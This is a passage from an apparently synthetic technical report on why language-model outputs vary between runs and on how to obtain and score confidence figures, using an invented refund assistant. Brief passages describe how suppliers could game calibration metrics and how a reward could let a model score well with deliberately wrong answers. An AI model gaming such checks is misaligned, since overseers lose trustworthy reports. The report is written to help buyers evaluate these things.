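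After that, the two texts differ more and more, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers to requests run alone with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first mismatch most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. In an agent, the mismatch can fall in the name of a tool. Hydari and Iqbal show how a few different tokens can make a refund agent escalate a case instead of looking up the order.

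The remaining causes lie outside the arithmetic, and a seed has no effect on them. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, and the shop can reach the same model through a different provider. The order database can also return different data or time out.

### What numerical precision changes

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation comes from rounding. They ran four open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice, stores each number in 16 bits, but only 7 of them hold the fractional digits. FP16 uses 10 bits for those digits and FP32 uses 23.

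The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Nine points is about three problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.71 points.

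On MATH500, a larger set, the reasoning model's text diverged between configurations on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was only about one point, so a tester would have judged the model badly irreproducible by comparing texts but stable by comparing average scores.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged. Higher precision makes changed tokens rare, but it doesn't fix the order of addition, so it can't guarantee identical output. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single run at temperature 0, and otherwise several sampled runs with an average and error bars.

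In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models on four types of chip, mixed each of ten test questions into batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeated each run 50 times. Most probabilities hardly changed. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it was similar for all the models and chips.

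This is because a model computes probabilities by first giving each token a score, and with two candidates the probability depends only on the difference between their scores. If rounding changes that difference by 0.04, a probability of 50% becomes 51%, but 99% becomes only 99.04%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester might be able to estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run, though they haven't shown how well this predicts changed answers. A shop that can see the probabilities could reasonably start its repeat tests with the requests on which "approve" and "refuse" had similar probabilities.

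Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Neither study explains the conflict, though their set-ups differ in several ways, including that Fu and colleagues used a single GPU. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to pass a consistency test by citing its batch size.

### What customers of commercial models get

Most shops would rent a model, so they couldn't choose its number format or batch size. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested models rented this way in October 2026. He sent 70 requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's, for a total of 14 deployments. Each request asked whether public documents on a blood glucose meter met a requirement.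 The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every request five times on each of two days.

Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their answer on at least one request. Within a single day, the number of requests with a changed answer ranged from 0 to 18 of 70. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to check whether a study had included at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. Of its five runs, one answered "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied", and three "Cannot determine". The two definite answers cited different studies in the same document.

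The cited evidence changed more often than the answer. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 requests and cited different passages on 23. A shop that checks only decisions would miss the changes in cited passages, which matter if a customer later asks for the reasons behind a refusal.

Temperature 0 was mostly unavailable. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature for its reasoning model also has no effect and causes no error. A test report that lists "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that the provider ignored. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0, but through Anthropic's service it still changed its answer on 4 of the 70 requests.

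With the models' reasoning turned down, more answers changed between runs in seven of the eight deployments that allowed this. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accessed through one route, the count rose from 14 to 42.

The route used to reach a model and the date of the run also affected whether outputs matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced varying output on 31 requests through Anthropic's service but on only 2 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer in all five runs on each day, but its answers changed overnight for one request on one route and two on the other. The shop's contract allows an hour between the two runs, so it would miss a change like that. A better version would add a third run a few days later and name the route along with the model. Five matching runs are also weak evidence that the answer to any one request is stable, since Suzuki calculates that they rule out only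 a chance of change above 45% per run.

Hosted services don't guarantee identical output, according to *GYROval* (2026), which quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". Suzuki writes that providers describe their seed settings as "best effort". As of late 2026, an organization that needs identical output has to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on machines that it or its supplier controls.

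### Identical output and what it costs

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, in which kernels add each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests share the batch. To combine 1,000 values, ordinary software might use four groups of 250 when four parts of the chip are free, and a different number of groups at a busier time. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same group size, such as 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232.

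He tested it by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also describes a seed they added for each request, which works at temperatures above 0. Sampled answers can therefore vary between seeds but repeat exactly when someone reuses a seed.

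Fixing the kernels isn't always enough. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the whole system has to be deterministic, including the parts that schedule requests and reuse earlier results. Suzuki's measurements support this. On his own server, with batch-invariant kernels, an open model returned identical output for all 700 calls over two days. In a larger test of 776 outputs, more than 110 changed when he lowered a scheduling setting and sent eight requests at a time, and 34 changed when he moved the system to another type of GPU. No one outside Suzuki's company has repeated these tests, but the results suggest that a contract should fix the hardware and the server settings as well as the model.

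Cost is the main reason why providers don't offer this by default. Ordinary kernels adapt to the batch because adapting is faster.

| Test | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS: Qwen3-8B in SGLang, two of three attention kernels | 24% to 46% more time, 34% on average |
| Suzuki: Gemma 4 31B, eight requests at a time | 18% more time |
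| Xin and colleagues: built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues: their own system on the same models | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |

The figures vary widely partly because the models, chips and loads differ. The first three also give the time for a whole job, whereas Xin and colleagues measured how long a user waits for each token. A supplier could accurately quote either "18% slower" or "ten times slower", so the buyer should ask for a measurement at the expected load.

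Xin and colleagues got close to normal speed because they found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. Differences arise when the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes only the values that determine which kernel is used, and tunes them in advance to the expected traffic. If the traffic is of a different type, Detent can take up to about four times as long.

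A shop may need identical output for only some requests. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch switched to slower kernels and speed fell to about 415 tokens a second. In their alternative, the server generates text quickly with ordinary kernels, then recomputes each stretch in a fixed way. If a token differs, the server resumes from that point. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't require determinism skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep most or all of the ordinary kernels and control the size or shape of the batches.

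### The case against forcing the same answer

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that all this work has the wrong aim. A language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and forcing it to give one answer hides its uncertainty. It also hides rare failures, and it makes a harmful output repeatable for anyone who discovers how to trigger it.

In one study, 17 models answered questions from four language-understanding tasks and reworded versions of the same questions. Each model answered either once at temperature 0 or ten times at temperature 0.7, with the most common of the ten answers counted. For Claude, the ratio of accuracy on the reworded questions to accuracy on the originals was between 0.79 and 0.82 with single answers and between 0.85 and 0.91 with the most common of ten. The ratio was higher with the most common of ten for almost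 all models and tasks.

This compares one attempt with ten, so some of the gain probably comes from voting. A majority vote over five runs raises Assistant A from 90% to 99% with no change to the model. The experiment also tests temperature 0, not batch-invariant kernels. With SGLang's seeds, a tester can draw ten different answers, take a majority vote and later replay each answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking whether an update has broken anything.

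Their point about rare failures is stronger. Suppose the model gives a 2% probability to paying a certain kind of fraudulent claim. At temperature 0, it would refuse the claim in every test. If the live service samples at temperature 1, it would pay about one such claim in fifty. Temperature 0 can also distort the average, because a request the assistant gets right 60% of the time counts as always right, and one it gets right 40% of the time counts as always wrong. GYROval cites a similar warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature may only turn variation between runs into variation between questions, or bias the result. The shop should therefore test the assistant at the settings its customers will get.

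The objection that determinism repeats the same error is also correct, and it matters for testing. If the supplier gives assistant A one fixed seed per request, A makes the same roughly 100 mistakes in every run. Its pass^5 rises from 59% to about 90%, the same as B's, although none of its decisions have improved. A new set of seeds would produce a different hundred mistakes. A pass^k test therefore needs a new seed for every run. Otherwise it measures only whether fixing the seed makes the runs identical.

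The shop can have both repeatability and variation if it uses two separate procedures. One is to keep a replayable record of each live decision. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the model's full input and output, each tool call and result, any retries and checks, and every change to the agent's state. The record should also include the model version, settings, seed and hardware. When a customer complains, an employee reruns the case using the stored tool results instead of the live database and payment system, so that the replay can't pay anyone. If the decision comes out the same, the staff can change one element at a time, such as the policy text, to see what caused it.

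With a rented model, the shop can still store all this, but a rerun may not match. Suzuki points out that a stored output records what the system produced but doesn't show that the system would still produce it. For refunds, the stored output is probably enough. A medical device manufacturer that must keep its technical documentation for ten years or more has better reason to pay for a model it can rerun, although the GPUs may not last that long.

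The other procedure is sampled runs, in which the tester sends each of the 1,000 requests several times with different seeds, at different hours and on different days. The tester uses these runs to estimate pass^k and the number of changed decisions, and to find the requests on which the assistant's decision varies. Over five runs, Assistant A's decision would vary on about 41% of requests and B's on none, including the hundred that B always gets wrong.

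## Getting a confidence figure from the system

Running a request several times also gives a rough confidence figure. If the system refuses a refund in four of five runs, the tester can attach 80% confidence to the refusal. Developers commonly use three other sources: the probabilities of the output tokens, a confidence figure included in the model's answer, and a small predictor trained on the model's internal calculations. These four sources can give very different figures for the same decision, so a test result means little unless the supplier names the source.

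### Four sources and their typical faults

| Source | Computation | Access needed | Extra cost per request | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | Close to 100% after reasoning, even for wrong answers |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number and read it from the text | Text only | A few tokens, or a full response if the model first reasons about its confidence | A few high values for almost everything |
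| Agreement | Run the request several times and take the share of runs that give the most common answer | Text only, with sampling switched on | Several full runs | High confidence in repeated mistakes |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal values for the request into a small trained predictor | The model's internals and labelled examples | Less than one token | Large errors on other kinds of task |

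Token probabilities take little extra computation because the model already produces them, but they measure how predictable the words are. A model that reasons first may already have written that the refund is too late, after which "refuse" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) tested token probabilities on a model that answered 63% of questions correctly. The average gap between confidence and success rate was 36 percentage points, which suggests an average confidence of about 99%. Right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, so the figures were still somewhat useful for ranking answers.

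Stated confidence is the obvious choice for an organisation that rents its model, because it needs no special access. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per maths question from three models that write out their reasoning. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the confidence figures for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

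How well a source works also depends on the model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran three open models 100 times on each question in seven test sets. They compared each confidence figure with the share of runs that were right, using the Brier score (the mean squared difference; lower is better). For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was the best or second-best low-compute method on nearly every set. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, stated confidence scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 that random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored.

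More runs make the agreement figure more precise, but not always more accurate. On trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b's score (lower is better) worsened from 0.127 with 5 runs to 0.141 with 20. If the most common answer is wrong, extra runs make the figure settle on the wrong value. Assistant B, which always makes the same hundred mistakes, would get a confidence figure of 100% on each of them.

Yang and colleagues found that probes beat random numbers on every model and test set when trained on the same kind of question as the test. One probe was trained on school maths problems, 93% of which its model solved. On SimpleQA, where the same model was right only 2% of the time, that probe scored 0.604 (lower is better), equivalent to a typical error of 78 percentage points. A probe trained on SimpleQA's kind of question scored 0.013.

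### This answer or this question

A confidence figure of 90% can mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right, or that the model would answer the question correctly about 90% of the time over many attempts. Yang and colleagues call it *response calibration* when confidence matches the first quantity and *capability calibration* when it matches the second.

The best figures for the two differ for assistant A, whose errors are random, but not for assistant B, whose errors always recur.

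| | Best capability figures | Best response figures |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% for every request | 100% for each right decision, 0% for each wrong one |
| Assistant B | 100% for 900 requests, 0% for 100 | The same |

Producing the ideal response figures for A would require already knowing which decisions are wrong, but a good response figure can use evidence from the run. For example, if A opened the wrong customer's order, the figure for that decision should drop, even though A still has a 90% chance of getting the request right on another attempt.

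The choice of event also changes the score. If A attaches 90% to every decision, its Brier score for capability is a perfect 0, but its expected score for responses is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected response score always equals the capability score plus the average variance of correctness, which here is 0.9 × 0.1. A supplier could truthfully report either score for the same confidence figures.

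The shop needs a response figure to decide whether to pay a particular refund. A capability figure is more useful before the run, such as when choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one, and it better predicts the results of repeated attempts. On 500 maths problems, Yang and colleagues used perfect response figures from a single run of Qwen3-8B to predict each problem's pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. The mean squared error was 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe. A perfect response figure is zero for a failed attempt, even on a problem that the model usually solves.

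Checking capability figures takes many more runs than checking response figures, which need only one run per request. With 100 runs per request, the shop would need 100,000 runs for its test set, and the measured success rate for a single request could still be off by about 10 points either way.

### Before or after the reasoning

A model that gives its confidence before it starts reasoning can base the figure only on the question, but after answering it can also use its reasoning and its answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to give a figure both before reasoning and after answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each model made 32 attempts at each maths problem. The early figure scored well if it was close to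 the share of the 32 attempts that succeeded, and the later figure scored well if it matched the result of the attempt it was given for.

The larger model's early confidence figures were nearly the same for problems it went on to solve (94% on average) and problems it got wrong (91%). After reasoning, the averages were 87% and 65%. For the smaller model, the gap between the two averages grew from 16 points to 29.

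Finlay and colleagues also compared the method with versions that give only one figure. For the smaller model, the method's later figure had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and success rate) of 2.8 points, against 5.9 for the best of the other versions. They used the same maths test to choose the best stage of training for each version, so all these results are probably a little flattering. For the larger model, a version that gave only an early figure had an error of 2.3 points, against 2.2 for the method, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

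A further test swapped the targets, so the early figure had to match the result of the single attempt and the later one the success rate over all 32. On maths, this made the smaller model's calibration slightly better and the larger model's worse. On three sets of questions from other fields, it made both models' calibration worse. The larger model's error on trivia rose from 11 points to 26, though a different training schedule may account for part of the increase.

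An agent's confidence estimate isn't always better when it is made after the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks and had a second agent, running the same model, estimate the chance of success. With Claude Opus 4.5, a solved task got a higher estimate than a failed one 64% of the time when the second agent saw only the task and the existing code, and 55% of the time when it reviewed the finished work. The two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's estimate. The reviewers using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of the tasks would succeed, but only 35% did.

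Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell for both successes and failures.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the opposite effect of timing in agents that carry out physical tasks. All eight models judged the final outcome more accurately after the task than before it, although they were still too optimistic. A reviewer may do better when it can see the result, such as whether a cup is on the table, than when it can only read code without running it. The shop should therefore test the assistant's confidence at the point where the shop will use the figure. For refunds, that is after the decision but before the payment.

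### Rescaling the figures

The easiest way to correct a model's confidence figures is to convert them with a formula, leaving the model itself unchanged. The developer fits the formula on requests with known answers. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) specifies that these requests must be separate from both the training and the test data.

Temperature scaling converts a confidence c into log odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides them by a constant T, and converts the result back into a probability. The temperature setting for sampling uses the same calculation, but temperature scaling changes the reported confidence without changing the decision. With T = 2.09, 99% becomes 90%, which turns the invented assistant that attached 99% to every decision into the one that attached 90%.

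Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another. The added constant matters for the version that gave right decisions 60% confidence and wrong ones 50%. Temperature scaling only multiplies the log odds, so it can't move 50%, where the log odds are zero. By also adding a constant, Platt scaling can push the 60% close to 100% and the 50% close to 0%.

Neither method changes the order of the figures if the multiplier is positive, so calibration can improve greatly while the ranking remains useless. Yang and colleagues used a more flexible rescaling method on Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and cut its SimpleQA score from 0.467 to 0.027. The model was right only 3% of the time, so giving every question a low figure was enough to achieve this. The rescaled figures had almost no correlation with how often the model got each question right.

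Rescaling can reduce calibration error more than a better prompt does. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating success, which reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 points to 30. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced it to 1 point. But for Claude, the bug-finding prompt also seemed to improve the ranking, which rescaling can't do.

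A formula fitted on one kind of task may fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied 13 language models that grade other models' answers, and tested 1,176 transfers between kinds of task such as school maths, programming and summarising. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. Most of the models were small and each test used only 24 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

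The change in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted whether a formula would transfer. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled data alone, unless the developer makes assumptions about how the tasks are related. If the shop starts selling concert tickets, its staff will have to decide some ticket refunds themselves before they can trust the rescaled figures.

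In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), however, Platt scaling fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on the other two without refitting. This may be because a formula that lowers confidence helps wherever the model is overconfident and does harm only where it isn't. Results also depend on how the confidence figure is produced. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that when the calibration data and the test were in different languages, the calibration error was 8 points for a method based on agreement and 14 for token probabilities.

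### Training the model to give better figures

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for poor confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 20% confidence, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

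If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also scores better by choosing answers that are more likely to be right. Without the reward's correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

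Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration error was 37 points with the ordinary reward and 3 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other question sets, the error was 46 points with the ordinary reward and 21 with the new one. The untrained model's error on those sets was 40, so ordinary training had made its calibration worse. The new reward helps on unfamiliar tasks, but an average error of 21 points is still too large for a shop to treat the confidence figures as accurate.

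Wang and colleagues found that such training doesn't remove the clustering at high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values the model outputs during training, and a model that almost always outputs 90% or 95% hardly ever outputs 30%, even on questions where 30% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

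They therefore added a stage before the reinforcement learning that trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidence figures. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate and that answer's own result. If 30 of the 50 were right, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then balanced the examples so that every target value was equally common. With this stage, the calibration error after reinforcement learning fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other tasks. The stage also improved four other training methods.

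A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can rescale the model's confidence figures. Both methods require a new test of the figures when the kind of request changes.

### Wording the requirement

A requirement on confidence has to specify how the figure is obtained, when it is obtained, and which event it refers to. For the refund assistant, it could read: "After choosing to pay or refuse, and before sending any money, the assistant shall state the probability that this decision matches the one the staff agreed on." An annex would contain the exact prompt, any rescaling formula, and the data used to fit that formula.

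The prompt should also specify the scale. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model with the extra training stage had a calibration error of 8.6 points on maths when it gave percentages, but 15.9 when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high". Without that stage, the calibration error on other tasks was lower with words (24.1 points) than with percentages (32.8).

The event that the confidence figure refers to needs to be defined as carefully as the prompt. Confidence that "this decision is right" doesn't cover the amount or the bank transfer. If the shop wants confidence that the whole case will end correctly, the staff have to check the final records as well as the decision.

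The shop also needs a rule for missing figures. Finlay and colleagues discarded responses without valid confidence figures, while Afrin and Shihab counted an unreadable figure as 50%. Discarding such responses would favour an assistant that leaves out the figure whenever a request is difficult. The shop could avoid this by limiting the number of missing figures and counting each one within the limit as 100% confidence if the decision was wrong and 0% if it was right.

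## Scoring the confidence figure

Once the requirement specifies the confidence figure's source and the event it refers to, the tester can record a figure for each of the shop's 1,000 requests and compare it with the right decisions. Suppose the assistant uses only three confidence values.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
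| 85% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The assistant is overconfident in every row, by 3, 5 and 10 points. But the decisions it marks with higher confidence are correct more often, so an employee who can check only 100 decisions should check the ones marked 85%. Testers usually summarise such results with one or more of three numbers. ECE measures calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score depends on both.

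To compute ECE, the tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − success rate|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. For the refund assistant, ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

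The Brier score needs no groups. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of answers. A right answer given with 98% confidence adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.98², or about 0.96. The average over the 1,000 decisions is 0.088, and the hundred wrong decisions account for 0.083 of it.

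AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Pairing each of 900 right decisions with each of 100 wrong ones gives 90,000 pairs. The right decision has higher confidence in 46,275 pairs and the same confidence in 30,450. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (46,275 + 15,225) / 90,000, or 0.68. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking averages 0.5.

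### A perfect ECE for a useless figure

The same three scores for the earlier invented versions of the assistant, all right on 900 requests, show how differently the measures rank them.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 90% or 85%, as above | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.68 |
| 90% to every decision | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 99% to every decision | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
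| 60% to right decisions, 50% to wrong ones | 0.410 | 0.169 | 1.00 |
| 97% to 800 decisions, 62% to 200 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.81 |

If the contract required only a low ECE, the supplier could pass by replacing every confidence figure with the assistant's overall accuracy, as in the version that attaches 90% to everything. That would take one line of code and would discard the useful ranking in the top row.

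Conversely, a contract that required only a high AUROC would allow poor calibration. The version with confidence figures of 60% and 50% would pass with a perfect AUROC, even though its ECE is 41 points.

AUROC also depends on the mix of requests. If the supplier added 500 trivial requests to the test and the assistant decided them all correctly with 99% confidence, AUROC would rise from 0.68 to 0.80, even though the assistant would be no better at separating right from wrong decisions among the original 1,000. Two AUROC figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test set, or at least from sets with a similar mix of easy and hard requests.

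### Why honest figures get the best Brier score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, explain that such a rule gives the best expected score to a model that reports its true belief. Suppose a decision has probability p of being right and the assistant reports q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

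This is lowest when q equals p, for the same reason that honest confidence earns the highest reward in Damani and colleagues' training method.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward overconfidence. Suppose the tester scored the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it, with lower scores being better. An assistant with a 90% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.18 for reporting 90% and 0.10 for reporting 100%, so it would do better by claiming certainty. With the Brier score, which squares the difference, it would expect 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.10 for reporting 100%, so it would do better by reporting honestly.

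In the refund example, replacing all three values with 90% improves ECE from 0.043 to 0 but worsens the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.090. If the supplier instead corrected the figures to the measured success rates of 95%, 85% and 75%, ECE would again be 0, but the Brier score would improve to 0.0855. AUROC would stay at 0.68, because the order of the figures wouldn't change.

The contract still needs a separate requirement on discrimination, because the differences in the Brier score are small. A pass mark of 0.09 would admit the version that gives 90% confidence every time. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. An assistant that gives its own accuracy, a, as its confidence in every decision scores a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A supplier could therefore meet almost any pass mark by choosing an easy test set.

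A buyer can partly correct for this by comparing the Brier score with a(1 − a), the score of a system with the same accuracy, a, that always reports a as its confidence. The version with 98%, 90% and 85% beats this baseline by 2.5%, while the one with 97% and 62% beats it by 22%.

### How grouping and sample size change ECE

Suppose another version of the assistant gives 500 decisions 99% confidence and the other 500 decisions 81%, and gets 450 right in each half. With ten groups of equal width, the two halves fall into different groups, each with a gap of 9 points between confidence and success rate, so ECE is 0.09. With five groups, all 1,000 decisions fall into the group from 80% to 100%, where average confidence and the success rate are both 90%, so ECE is 0.

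Merging groups can lower ECE or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A supplier who wants a low figure therefore has reason to use a few wide groups, so the buyer should set the groups in the contract. The contract should also specify which group includes a figure on the edge between two, such as 90% when the usual ten groups are used, because models often report round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models and found that those without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports on one set of questions.

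Researchers don't all use the same groups. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten of equal width, while Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tried a smoothed version of ECE, which has no hard edges between groups. It gave 0.059 instead of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.115 instead of 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini looks almost twice as badly calibrated as Claude with the smoothed version, but only modestly worse with ten groups.

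In small samples, ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated system. If a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and each has a 90% chance of being right, the number of right answers will often be 87 or 92 instead of 90. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so it averages about 0.024. With 1,000 such answers in one group, the average falls to about 0.008, but if the tester splits them into ten groups of 100, it is about 0.024 again.

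This puts informative figures at a disadvantage. A perfectly calibrated assistant making 1,000 decisions would have an average ECE of about 0.013 if it gave 95% for 600 of them, 85% for 300 and 75% for 100, but 0.008 if it gave 90% every time.

A tester can use simulation to estimate how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. For each decision, the computer randomly marks the answer right or wrong, with the stated confidence as the probability of "right", and then computes ECE for the simulated results. Repeating this several thousand times shows what values a perfectly calibrated assistant would get with the same confidence figures. For the assistant with 98%, 90% and 85%, the average would be about 0.01, so most of the measured 0.043 is real miscalibration. The Brier score also has random error, but a small sample doesn't bias it up or down.

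### Good averages over a badly calibrated group

All three scores can look acceptable while the confidence figures are badly wrong for one kind of request. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000 requests involve gift cards, and the assistant gives 90% confidence on every request. It decides 855 of the 900 ordinary requests correctly and 45 of the 100 gift-card requests. That makes 900 correct decisions in total, so ECE is still 0 and the Brier score is still 0.090. But the assistant is 5 points underconfident on ordinary requests and 45 points overconfident on gift-card requests. Its Brier score on gift-card requests alone is 0.45.

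The remedy is to compute the scores separately for each kind of request that matters to the shop. The list of kinds has to be fixed before the test, because with enough ways to divide the requests, some group will always look bad by chance. Each group also needs enough cases, because with only 20 gift-card requests, a perfectly calibrated assistant that reports 90% confidence on each would still have an average ECE of about 5 points.

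### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to test the confidence that models state in words. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. A quarter of the questions concern moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and a third set asks for specific words from well-known books. The last 50 are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered each question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right.

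The table has a selection of the results. The "constant confidence" column is a(1 − a), calculated from each model's accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
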